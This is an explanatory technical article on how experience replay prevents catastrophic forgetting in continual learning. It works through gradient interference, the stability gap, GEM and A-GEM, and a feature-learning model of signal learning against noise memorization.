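# How experience replay prevents catastrophic forgetting: a feature-learning account

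## Sequential training, forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of a neural network's accuracy on an earlier task, caused by training on later ones. Each task is one dataset in a sequence, and the network learns it before the next one arrives. The study of such sequences is called continual learning. Experience replay means storing examples of earlier tasks and mixing them into later training. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) calls replay perhaps the most widely used continual learning method. Replay is simple to program and works well in most tests.

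### Why later training erases earlier learning

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label, by way of one or more hidden layers of intermediate values. Training also needs a loss: a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples with known answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

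θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats the step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples.

The step depends on the data only through L. If L covers only the newest task's examples, it does not penalize weight changes that ruin performance on an older task.

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its loss is the squared error. Task 1 is the input (1, 0) with target 1, and the weights (1, 0) solve it. Task 2 is the input (1, 1) with target 0. The output for task 2 starts at 1, and the gradient is the same for both weights, so training lowers them equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). That solves task 2, but the output for task 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Gradient descent on both examples together would reach (1, −1), which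 solves both tasks, but on the second example alone it stops at the solution to task 2 nearest the starting weights. This is an example of interference, in which an update that lowers the loss on one task raises it on another.

Large networks behave in much the same way. A network that forgets its first task during sequential training can often learn both tasks when the examples are interleaved. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that this rules out a lack of capacity as the cause.

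Features are the easiest way to describe what training stores in the weights. A feature is a direction in the input, or in a hidden layer, that carries information about the label. Suppose a network learns to recognize bicycles. Each image is a list of pixel values, so it is a point in a space of many dimensions, and (simplifying a good deal) a wheel shifts that point in a characteristic direction. A neuron whose weights line up with that direction responds strongly to wheels. If the next task is to recognize motorcycles, wheels are useful again, and the new training may even strengthen what the old task needs. If the next task is instead to sort vehicles by color, wheels are still in every picture but carry no information about the label, so reducing the loss no longer requires the neuron's weights to stay lined up with the wheel direction.

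*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) uses a similar example, with cars first and bicycles second. It represents each task's feature as a vector of length 1. The inner product of a neuron's weights with that vector measures how much of the feature the neuron has learned.

### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure compares two test results. Take the accuracy on task j after training session i, and subtract the accuracy on task j just after the network learned it. A negative result means forgetting; a positive one means that later training helped. Researchers call this quantity backward transfer. Here is a table for three tasks, with invented figures, in percent:

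| | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on task 1 | 96 | 71 | 58 |
| Accuracy on task 2 | – | 94 | 77 |
| Accuracy on task 3 | – | – | 95 |

After the third session, the figure is 58 − 96 = −38 points for task 1 and 77 − 94 = −17 points for task 2. The average final accuracy, about 77%, does not show these losses. A network that scores 0% on one of two tasks and 100% on the other averages 50% whether it forgot the first task completely or never learned the second.

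Ding and colleagues need a more precise definition for their proofs. They consider tasks with two possible labels and speak of catastrophic forgetting only if the probability of error on a new example from task k is close to zero just after training on that task and close to one half, which is chance level, after some later task. A task that the network never learned therefore does not count as forgotten.

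### Replay as an algorithm

Replay changes the training loop in four places:

1. Store: during or after each task, put some of its examples, with their labels, into a buffer.
2. Sample: at every step of later training, draw a random batch from the buffer.
3. Mix: compute the loss on a batch of new data and the loss on the replayed batch, and add them, with weights if desired: L_total = L_current + L_replay.
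4. Update: take one gradient step on the sum.

The old tasks are now back in the loss, and the gradients from stored examples can offset those from new data.

Replay methods also differ in how much old data they store. Most benchmarks assume a small buffer, perhaps a hundred examples per class. This takes little storage, but the network trains repeatedly on the same few old examples. Full replay stores everything, so at task m the network trains on all the data from tasks 1 to m, starting from the weights it had after task m − 1. Ding and colleagues analyze a version that weights every task equally, so by the tenth task the newest data get a tenth of the weight in the average loss. Full replay also requires more computation as tasks accumulate. With ten tasks of equal size and one pass over the data in each session, it processes 55 tasks' worth of examples, while sequential training processes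 ten.

Retraining from scratch uses the same data as full replay but starts from random weights instead of the old ones. Continued training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results, according to van de Ven and colleagues, and practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network periodically despite the expense. So the starting weights can matter even when no data are missing.

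### Three settings, and one head or several

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends on what the network must predict at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST, which divides a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity along with the input and only has to choose among that task's classes, such as 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the question is the same for every task, such as whether a digit is even or odd, but the inputs change and the network does not receive the task's identity. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among the classes of all the tasks, such as the ten digits.

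The settings also differ in the output layer. A head is a group of output units that compete to give the answer. Task-incremental learning allows a separate head for each task because it is always clear which head to use. The other two settings normally use a single head for all tasks.

The same authors trained networks in all three settings on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. Split CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, divided into ten tasks of ten kinds each. The table gives final test accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks. The replay buffer held 100 examples per class.

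| Data and setting | No replay | Replay | All tasks trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 60.1 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 19.9 | 88.8 | 98.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100, task-incremental | 61.4 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | 18.4 | 39.0 | 46.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 7.7 | 37.6 | 49.8 |

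The 19.9% in the third row is about what a network would score if it got the last two digits right and the other eight wrong. Replaying 100 examples per digit, out of some 6,000, raises this to 88.8%. Part of the reason is specific to the class-incremental setting. A network that learns 0 against 1, and later 2 against 3, never has to tell a 1 from a 2 during training unless replay puts both in the same update. Methods that only protect old weights do not combine old and new digits this way. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, scored 99.1% in the task-incremental setting but 20.6% in the class-incremental one.

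Replay was less effective on the photographs. Even with a buffer holding a fifth of the training data (100 of 500 images per class), class-incremental accuracy was 12 points lower than when the network trained on all the data together. The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens to early features, because the authors had trained the first five layers on a similar dataset and then frozen them, so forgetting could occur only in the later layers.

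### From rehearsal to CLEAR

Early neural network researchers knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but expected the damage to be mild. Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this by training a network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had mastered them, and then on the facts that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos, to 1% five rounds later, and to zero by the fifteenth round. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list gradually, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called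 the network's forgetting catastrophic.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in models of human memory. Training on more items could also make these models worse at telling studied items from new ones. Both papers attributed the problem to the single set of weights that all items share. Sharing weights also lets a network generalize, so giving it up was not an attractive solution.

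French describes experiments in which a network that seemed to have completely forgotten its old associations could relearn them very quickly, though later work showed that this was not always so. The fast relearning was an early hint that hidden features can remain after the network's outputs are no longer accurate.

In the 1990s, researchers tried several remedies for forgetting, including rehearsal, the older name for replay. In rehearsal, the trainer retrains the network on some of the old items when new ones arrive. Anthony Robins reviewed and tested this method in 1995. He also proposed a variant, called pseudorehearsal, for cases in which the old data are gone. Before the new training begins, the trainer feeds random patterns to the network and records its outputs. The trainer then replays these pairs in place of real examples. Pseudorehearsal worked reasonably well on simple problems.

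The term "experience replay" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, introduced it to avoid wasting experiences rather than to prevent forgetting. Existing algorithms used each experience once and discarded it, although some experiences were rare and others, such as those involving damage, were hard or harmful to obtain. Presenting experiences to the network repeatedly made learning markedly faster. Lin gave two warnings that still apply. Replay helps only as long as the rules of the environment do not change quickly, and replaying one experience too often makes the network too specific to it.

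The buffer also helps in reinforcement learning, where successive moments in a game resemble one another and a network that trains on them in order gets long runs of nearly identical examples. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that drawing at random from the buffer breaks these correlations and makes the updates less erratic. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still gives this as a main reason for replay, along with preventing feedback loops in which a program gets stuck in one region of a game. The Atari system kept only its most recent experiences, so its buffer did not protect skills learned long before.

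*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) combined the two lines of work in a method called CLEAR. Half of each training batch is new experience and half comes from the buffer. When the buffer is full, CLEAR uses reservoir sampling, which chooses at random what to keep so that the buffer remains a uniform sample of all experience so far. An additional loss term penalizes differences between the network's current outputs on replayed experience and the outputs it gave when that experience was new.

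Their test cycled repeatedly through three tasks in a simulated environment. On one of them, a puzzle with keys and doors, a network trained on that task alone averaged 19.9 over the whole run. A network trained on all three at once averaged 20.6, so the tasks were compatible. Training on the tasks in turn brought the score down to 10.9. CLEAR raised it to 18.1, and to 16.6 without the additional penalty, so replay alone accounts for most of the recovery. Filling the batches entirely with replayed experience gave a score of only 13.4, so more replay was not always better. The size of the buffer mattered surprisingly little. The score was still 18.1 when the buffer had room for only 5 million of the 900 million frames, although the authors saw slightly more forgetting and suspected overfitting to the few stored examples.

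All of these scores measure the network's output, so they don't show what replay changes inside the network. Replay could produce a good score by preserving the old features during new training, by letting them decay and then rebuilding them, or by correcting only the output layer and leaving the hidden layers much as sequential training would.

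## How gradients from stored examples offset those from new data

Each replay training step combines a gradient from the new data with one from the stored examples. A short calculation gives the combined step's effect on the old task's loss.

Let λ be the replay share, meaning the weight of the stored examples in the loss; the new data have weight 1 − λ. Adding the two losses with equal weight, as in the training loop above, corresponds to λ = 1/2. Write g_new for the gradient of the loss on the new data, g_buffer for the gradient on the stored examples, and g_old for the gradient on the whole old task, including examples that the buffer does not hold. One step changes the weights by

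Δθ = −η[(1 − λ) g_new + λ g_buffer]

If the step is small, the old task's loss changes by roughly the inner product of g_old with Δθ. (To get the inner product of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. It is positive if the angle between the vectors is less than 90° and negative if it is more.) With angle brackets for the inner product, this gives

ΔL_old ≈ −η[(1 − λ)⟨g_old, g_new⟩ + λ⟨g_old, g_buffer⟩]

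The first term is the effect of the new data. If ⟨g_old, g_new⟩ is positive, training on the new task lowers the old task's loss even without replay. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call this transfer, and they call the case of a negative inner product interference. The inner product is symmetric, so when it is negative, a step on either task's data raises the other task's loss.

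The second term is the effect of replay. If the buffer holds all the old data, g_buffer equals g_old and the term is λ times the squared length of g_old, which is never negative. A small buffer gives only an estimate of g_old, and a bad enough estimate can make this term harmful too.

Suppose that g_old = (1, 0), g_new = (−0.5, 1) and g_buffer = g_old. Then ⟨g_old, g_new⟩ = −0.5 and ⟨g_old, g_buffer⟩ = 1, so

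ΔL_old ≈ −η[−0.5(1 − λ) + λ] = −η(1.5λ − 0.5)

Without replay, the old loss rises by 0.5η per step. It stops rising when the replay share λ is 1/3, and falls at any larger share. The new loss changes by −η(1.25 − 1.75λ) per step, so it falls as long as λ is less than 5/7. Any share between 1/3 and 5/7 therefore reduces both losses, even though the two tasks' gradients conflict.

For any pair of interfering tasks, the break-even share is

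λ* = −⟨g_old, g_new⟩ / (⟨g_old, g_buffer⟩ − ⟨g_old, g_new⟩)

This share changes from step to step, so a fixed λ is sometimes too small and sometimes larger than necessary. In practice, the exact choice often matters little. When Rolnick and colleagues reduced the replay share in CLEAR from a half to a quarter, the score on the keys puzzle fell only from 18.1 to 17.9, though a little forgetting returned.

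### Compromise or joint solution

Repeated steps with a fixed λ approach a minimum of the combined loss. Whether this minimum is good for both tasks depends on the tasks and the number of weights.

In a simple example, a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. Both tasks have the input 1, but the target is 1 for the old task and 0 for the new one, so the losses are (w − 1)² and w². No value of w makes both zero, and training with replay stops at w = λ. With equal shares, w is 0.5 and each task has a loss of 0.25. Increasing λ to 0.9 cuts the old loss to 0.01 but raises the new one to 0.81. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) shows more generally that, for quadratic losses with the same curvature and equal weight, the joint solution is the average of the tasks' separate solutions.

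The two-weight network from the previous section can solve both tasks. Its losses are (w₁ − 1)² for the old task and (w₁ + w₂)² for the new one, and both are zero at (1, −1). The old loss does not depend on w₂, so w₂ can change to fit the new task without affecting the old one. Replay now leads to (1, −1) for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. Both gradients are zero at this point, whereas in the one-weight network they had opposite signs and only their weighted sum was zero.

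Rolnick and colleagues reserve the term "interference" for tasks that are incompatible within one model even when it trains on them together, such as learning to drive on the left and on the right. Replay cannot remove this kind of conflict. In this account, interference refers to the effect of a single update, so it can also occur between compatible tasks, as in the two-weight network.

### Why old accuracy drops first

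Replay reaches the joint solution in the two-weight network, but by an indirect path. The table shows training from (1, 0), the solution to the old task, with λ = 1/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The buffer contains the old task's only example, so this is full replay.

| Step | Old task's output (target 1) | New task's output (target 0) | Length of replay gradient | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
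| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

At step 0, the old loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the new data alone determine the step. After this step, the old task has a small error and therefore a small gradient. If g_old shrinks by a factor of ten, the interference term also shrinks by a factor of ten, but the replay term shrinks by a factor of a hundred. The break-even share is therefore close to 1 near the old minimum, and equal shares do not prevent further damage. This damage increases the replay gradient, while progress on the new task reduces the gradient from new data. By step 8, the break-even share is below 1/2 and the old task starts to recover.

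Replay acts as a feedback loop that corrects errors on the old task, so it has no effect until some error appears. A smaller learning rate hardly helps, because the old output in this example would fall to about 0.73 even with extremely small steps.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, found the same pattern in real networks and named it the stability gap. Accuracy on old tasks drops sharply just after a switch, then partly or fully recovers. Most researchers had missed this because they tested their networks only at the end of each task, while De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step. On Split-MiniImagenet, which divides photographs of 100 kinds of object into 20 tasks, a network with replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%. The lowest accuracy on each earlier task, at any time after the network had learned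 it, averaged 0.5%, which is worse than guessing. With a test only every thousand steps, that average was 3.6%.

The drop is larger when the tasks differ more. In another experiment, three tasks used the same handwritten digits at different angles. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80° reduced final average accuracy by 6.6 points, but reduced average minimum accuracy from 94.3% to 69.2%.

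De Lange and colleagues attribute the stability gap to the feedback described above. On Split MNIST, they found that the length of the replay gradient was close to zero at the start of a new task and grew once the first updates had damaged performance on the old tasks. The network then relearned the stored examples, so replay maintains old accuracy at least partly by restoring it. Elastic weight consolidation has the same weakness because its penalty on weight changes has zero gradient until the weights have moved, and they observed a stability gap there too.

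### Later explanations of the stability gap

Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, stored all the old data and the gap remained. A small buffer is an imperfect substitute for that data, but a better buffer would not have closed the gap. The table gives their results, in percent, for training with several passes over the data. The minimum is averaged over earlier tasks, and the final accuracy over all tasks.

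| Data | Small buffer: minimum | Small buffer: final | Full replay: minimum | Full replay: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 83.1 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 33.2 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 12.4 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 32.2 |

Full replay raises both figures, but a gap of about ten points remains in every row. But this gap is not inevitable. The same researchers saw no clear drops on the photographs when they used a single pass over the data and a lower learning rate.

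Accuracy can drop when training moves to new data, even if the task stays the same. *Chunking* (2023) divided ordinary image datasets into ten random portions and trained on them one after another. Accuracy dropped suddenly at the start of new portions in almost every experiment, with and without replay. *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (Kamath et al., 2024) found such drops even when all earlier data was kept. This is probably because a network fits the examples it has trained on more closely than unseen ones of the same kind, so a new portion initially produces a larger gradient than the old data.

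Kamath et al. also found a straight path of low loss from the old weights to the next solution, but gradient descent did not take it. The two-weight network has such a path too. Moving directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1) never changes the old output. Gradient descent leaves this path at the first step because the new task's gradient is the same for both weights.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this holds in reinforcement learning. They trained four algorithms on simple balancing problems, with three tasks that differed only in how the algorithm received its observations. The algorithms could train on all past tasks throughout. Averaged over 50 runs, each algorithm's performance still dropped sharply after at least one task switch. For two of them, performance stayed high along the straight line between the weights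 at the end of one task and those at the end of the next, although it dipped during training. For the other two, performance also dropped along the line, though a curved path might still avoid the drop.

The optimizer can make the detour longer. Many networks train with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. The replay gradient then has to overcome the accumulated steps as well as the latest gradient from the new data. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) attribute part of the gap to this overshoot. They reduced the gap with an optimizer that temporarily rescales the network's weights when its predictions become uncertain. Momentum cannot be the whole cause, because the gap also appeared in the two-weight network, which was trained without it.

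Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, looked for the part of the network where the drop occurs. They trained networks with a buffer of 2,000 images and compared the network's own output layer with a classifier that used the same hidden features but assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. They calculated these averages from all the training data seen so far. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the largest drop on an old task was 54.0% of its earlier accuracy with the output layer and 13.9% with the class averages. On ImageNet100, the figures were 61.6% and 28.8%.

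Most of the loss thus came from the output layer, while the hidden features remained usable. However, the measure includes both permanent and temporary losses, and testing only once per pass over the data could have missed brief drops in either readout.

### Methods based on the same inner product

Several well-known methods intervene directly on the inner product of old and new gradients. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the first of these, known as GEM. They thought that training on a small buffer would obviously lead to overfitting, so they used the stored examples only to check the new gradient. GEM computes a gradient g_k on the stored examples of each earlier task k and requires

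⟨g, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

where g is the gradient on the new data. If g fails the test for any task, GEM replaces it with the closest vector that passes for all of them. The method assumes that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent their task. Unlike a penalty on all change, the rule allows old tasks to improve. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, with one pass over the data, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86%, against 53% for ordinary sequential training.

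GEM is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every old task at every step, and must then solve a small optimization problem. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced all the constraints with one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the whole buffer and computes its gradient, g_ref. If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is negative, it uses

g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩) g_ref

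This removes the part of the new gradient that opposes g_ref. However, the guarantee is weaker, because one old task may get worse as long as the average over the buffer does not.

With the gradients of the first example, g = (−0.5, 1) and g_ref = (1, 0), A-GEM gives (0, 1). Replay at the break-even share of 1/3 gives (0, 2/3), which has the same direction. In general, when the gradients conflict, A-GEM steps in the same direction as replay at the break-even share. When they agree, it does not use the stored examples.

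A-GEM therefore prevents further damage, to a first approximation, but does not repair damage that has already occurred. In the two-weight network with a learning rate of 0.1, its first step lowers the old output from 1 to 0.8 because g_ref is still zero and so does not constrain the update. After that, A-GEM changes only the second weight. It solves the new task, but the old output stays at 0.8, whereas replay would bring it back to 1.

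Plain replay soon did better in experiments. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) compared it with A-GEM on Permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels of the digits in its own way. With one stored example per class, average accuracy was 70.2% for replay and 62.1% for A-GEM. With 15 examples per class, the figures were 79.4% and 66.0%, so replay also gained more from a larger buffer. A-GEM did not completely fit even the stored examples.

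Overfitting was a worry, and the networks with replay in the same experiments did memorize the buffer, but they still improved on unseen examples of the old tasks. In a test with two rotated-digit tasks, further training on ten stored images alone reduced accuracy on the first task from 85% to 40%. Adding the second task's data to this training gave better results, except when the rotation made the tasks nearly contradictory.

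When Hess and colleagues combined replay with GEM's projection, final accuracy rose from 91.9% to 93.7% on Rotated MNIST but fell from 48.6% to 23.9% on Domain CIFAR-100. Adding A-GEM's projection to replay made almost no difference. This may be because A-GEM changes the step only if the inner product of the mixed gradient with g_old is negative. That inner product is the expression in square brackets in the formula for the old loss, and it is negative only when the replay share is below break-even. In one of the experiments with a single pass over the data, this never happened.

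Meta-Experience Replay, or MER, is the method of Riemer and colleagues. GEM and A-GEM correct a conflict between gradients after it has arisen, whereas MER tries to find weights at which fewer conflicts arise. For two random examples i and j, the ideal objective is to minimize

L_i + L_j − α⟨g_i, g_j⟩

where L_i and g_i are the loss and gradient on example i, and α sets the importance of agreement between gradients. Minimizing this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive. MER approximates it with a series of steps on single examples, new and stored. It then moves the weights only part of the way from their starting point to their end point.

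Riemer and colleagues checked whether this changed the gradients. They recorded the average inner product between gradients on incoming examples and on random past examples:

| Data | Plain replay | MER |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 20 tasks | −0.569 | +0.042 |
| Rotated MNIST, 20 tasks | −1.652 | +0.017 |
| Permuted MNIST, 100 tasks | −1.280 | +0.131 |

Under plain replay, new examples interfere with old ones on average throughout training, and replay offsets this interference without removing it. The positive values for MER are tiny, so it mainly eliminated most of the interference. MER also outperformed GEM, especially with small buffers. With 200 stored examples, final accuracy on Rotated MNIST was 77.4% for MER and 67.4% for GEM.

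MER has had mixed results against plain replay. In the 2019 comparison by Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, MER scored 81.2% on Permuted MNIST with 15 examples per class, compared with 79.4% for plain replay. On Split CIFAR with one example per class, MER scored 49.7% to plain replay's 56.2% and took more than six times as long to train. The comparison may be unfair to MER because it allowed only one inner step at a time, and the agreement between gradients comes from taking several. Researchers have since returned to gradient alignment in training language models.

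### From one step to many

The inner products describe only a single step at the current weights, not how the weights came to have those gradients or what thousands of such steps produce. Suppose the buffer contains a photograph of a bicycle against a brick wall. Training can lower the loss on this photograph by strengthening the network's response to wheels or to the particular pattern of bricks, but only the first change helps the network recognize other bicycles. Which response grows faster depends on how strong and how frequent the wheel is compared with the random detail in each picture. A model of this has to follow the neuron's weights throughout training.

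## How a network learns a feature or memorizes noise

Ding and colleagues analyze replay using a model that represents the wheel and the brick wall in the bicycle photograph as two separate vectors. With only one task, the model is simple enough that we can calculate by hand how fast a network learns each vector.

### The data and the network

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input that consists of two patches. Each patch is a vector of d numbers:

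feature patch = α·y·v

noise patch = ξ

Here v is the task's feature, a unit vector, and the signal strength α is the size of the feature in each example. The label sets the sign of the feature patch, so a network that has learned v can always recover the label. The noise ξ is a random Gaussian vector, drawn independently of the label and separately for each example. It has standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v and no component along v.

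When d is large, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost always close to σ√d, so the SNR is α/(σ√d). Any two of these vectors are also almost at right angles. In the simulations by Ding and colleagues, where d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the inner product of a noise vector with itself is about 10, but with another example's noise vector it is typically only about 0.3 in size. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to the noise in one training image and hardly at all to the noise in the others.

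The network has R neurons with weight vectors w₁ to w_R. Each neuron takes the inner product of its weights with each patch and cubes the result. The output is the sum of all these responses:

F(x) = Σ_r [⟨w_r, α·y·v⟩³ + ⟨w_r, ξ⟩³]

The sign of F is the predicted label. The model is a very small convolutional network, because each neuron applies the same weights to both patches. Training changes only these weights, since the output layer just adds up the neurons' responses.

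The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yF)), averaged over n training examples. It is close to zero when yF is large and positive, that is, when the network gives the right label with confidence.

Two inner products describe everything that matters about a neuron. Signal learning, Γ = ⟨w, v⟩, measures how far its weights line up with the feature. Noise memorization, Φ = ⟨w, ξ⟩, measures how far they line up with the noise in one particular training example. In terms of these quantities, for each training example,

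yF = Σ_r [α³Γ³ + (yΦ)³]

A large Γ makes yF large for every example at once. A large yΦ does so for only one example.

### How Γ and Φ grow

The gradient of the logistic loss gives each example a weight

ℓ = 1/(1 + e^(yF))

At the start of training, F is close to zero, so ℓ is about 1/2. By the time yF reaches 5, ℓ has fallen to 0.007, and the example has almost no further influence on the weights.

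One gradient step adds the following vector to a neuron's weights, where the sum runs over the training examples:

(3η/n) Σ_j ℓ_j [α³Γ²v + y_jΦ_j²ξ_j]

The factor of 3 and the squares come from the derivative of z³, which is 3z². To find the change in Γ, take the inner product with v. The noise terms vanish because the noise is at right angles to the feature, which leaves

Γ ← Γ + 3ηℓα³Γ²

where ℓ is now the average over all examples. (With several tasks, related features add further terms to this update.) To find the change in Φ for one example, take the inner product with that example's noise vector. The other examples' noise contributes little, so

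yΦ ← yΦ + (3ηℓ/n)σ²d·Φ²

Both updates include the learning rate η and the weight ℓ. In the first update, one factor of α comes from the feature patch and two from the neuron's squared response to it, (αΓ)². In the second, σ²d is the squared length of the noise vector.

Only the second update has a factor of 1/n. The loss is an average, so each example's gradient is divided by n. All n examples contain the feature, so their contributions add up and cancel this factor. Each noise vector occurs in just one example, so its contribution remains divided by n and more data favors the feature.

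Both updates are always positive. A Γ that starts below zero rises toward zero but slows down as the square shrinks, whereas one that starts above zero grows faster and faster. A neuron with a negative initial Γ therefore never matters much. The same applies to yΦ. The neurons that happen to start with the largest positive values do most of the learning.

### Which grows first

Squared growth magnifies a head start. Suppose two quantities start at 0.1 and 0.05, and each grows at a rate equal to its square. After 9 units of time, the first has reached 1 and the second only about 0.09, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. If each had grown in proportion to its size, the ratio would have stayed at 2.

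More generally, if x grows at a rate of cx², then 1/x falls at the constant rate c. So x becomes very large after a time of about 1/(c·x₀), where x₀ is its starting value. Doubling x₀ halves this time.

The starting weights are random, with a standard deviation of σ₀. Γ therefore starts at around σ₀, while Φ starts at around σ₀·σ√d because the noise vector has a length of σ√d rather than 1. Substituting these values gives the number of steps that each quantity needs:

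T_feature ≈ 1/(3ηℓα³σ₀)

T_noise ≈ n/(3ηℓσ₀(σ√d)³)

Almost everything cancels in the ratio:

T_noise/T_feature ≈ n·SNR³

The feature grows first if this ratio is greater than 1, that is, if SNR³ is above roughly 1/n. With all constants set to one, the threshold for the SNR is 0.46 for 10 examples, 0.22 for 100 and 0.10 for 1,000. If the SNR is halved, the network needs eight times as many examples.

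The exponent of 3 combines a factor of SNR² from the growth rates with a factor of SNR from the starting values. The neuron's response to the feature patch, αΓ, grows by 3ηℓα² times its own square, and its response to the noise patch grows by 3ηℓσ²d/n times its own square, so the ratio of the rates is n·SNR². The starting values contribute the other factor of SNR because a weaker feature also produces a weaker response before training.

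The table applies the formulas to a neuron with Γ and yΦ both starting at 0.1, a noise vector of length 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and ℓ fixed at 1/2.

| Examples | SNR | n·SNR³ | Steps for the feature | Steps for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 2,470 | 670 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2,470 | 6,670 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 310 | 670 |

The first two rows have the same feature at the same strength, but the network memorizes noise with 10 examples and learns the feature with 100.

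### Why both outcomes fit the training data

Whichever quantity grows first makes yF large on the training examples. This reduces ℓ to almost zero, and because ℓ multiplies both updates, both quantities nearly stop growing. In the first row of the table, Γ has risen only from 0.10 to 0.14 by the time the noise responses become large. The network then fits all ten examples, so the loss provides almost no gradient to strengthen the feature further.

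The difference appears on new examples, which contain the same feature but different noise. If Γ is large, the network classifies them correctly. If only the Φ values are large, the weights consist mainly of old noise vectors, and their inner product with a new noise vector is as likely to be positive as negative. This inner product is small, but under the model's assumptions it is still larger than the response to the feature, which has hardly grown. Ding and colleagues prove that the network then misclassifies a new example with probability close to one half. High accuracy on the examples in a replay buffer is therefore weak evidence that a network still has the feature.

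*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proved that this division is sharp. The network's neurons output zero for negative inputs and raise positive ones to a power q greater than 2. If n·SNR^q is large enough, the training loss falls below any chosen target and the test loss is also small. If n·SNR^q is small enough, the training loss still falls below the target, but the test loss stays at a constant level however small the target is. Only a narrow band between the two cases remains unresolved. Setting q = 3 gives the condition derived above.

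The proof divides training into two stages. In the first, ℓ stays roughly constant, so the feature and the noise grow almost independently, as in the calculation here. In the second, ℓ shrinks and the equations for the feature and the noise become coupled, but the gap between them from the first stage persists until the loss is close to zero.

### When a network learns some examples and memorizes the rest

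The same network can both learn a feature and memorize noise. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) introduced the patch-based data model to study why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy when the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

In their main example, each class has two features, such as wheels and headlights for a car. Eighty percent of the images show both features of their class, 10% show only the first, and 10% show only the second. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. It then memorizes the noise in the remaining 10%. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy is 90%.

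The growth equations suggest why the network does not learn the second feature instead. Images the network already classifies confidently have ℓ close to zero, so only the remaining images strengthen the missing feature. The noise in each of those images grows as fast as before. If 10 images out of 100 remain, the threshold for the missing feature rises from 0.22 to 0.46, as if the dataset contained only those ten.

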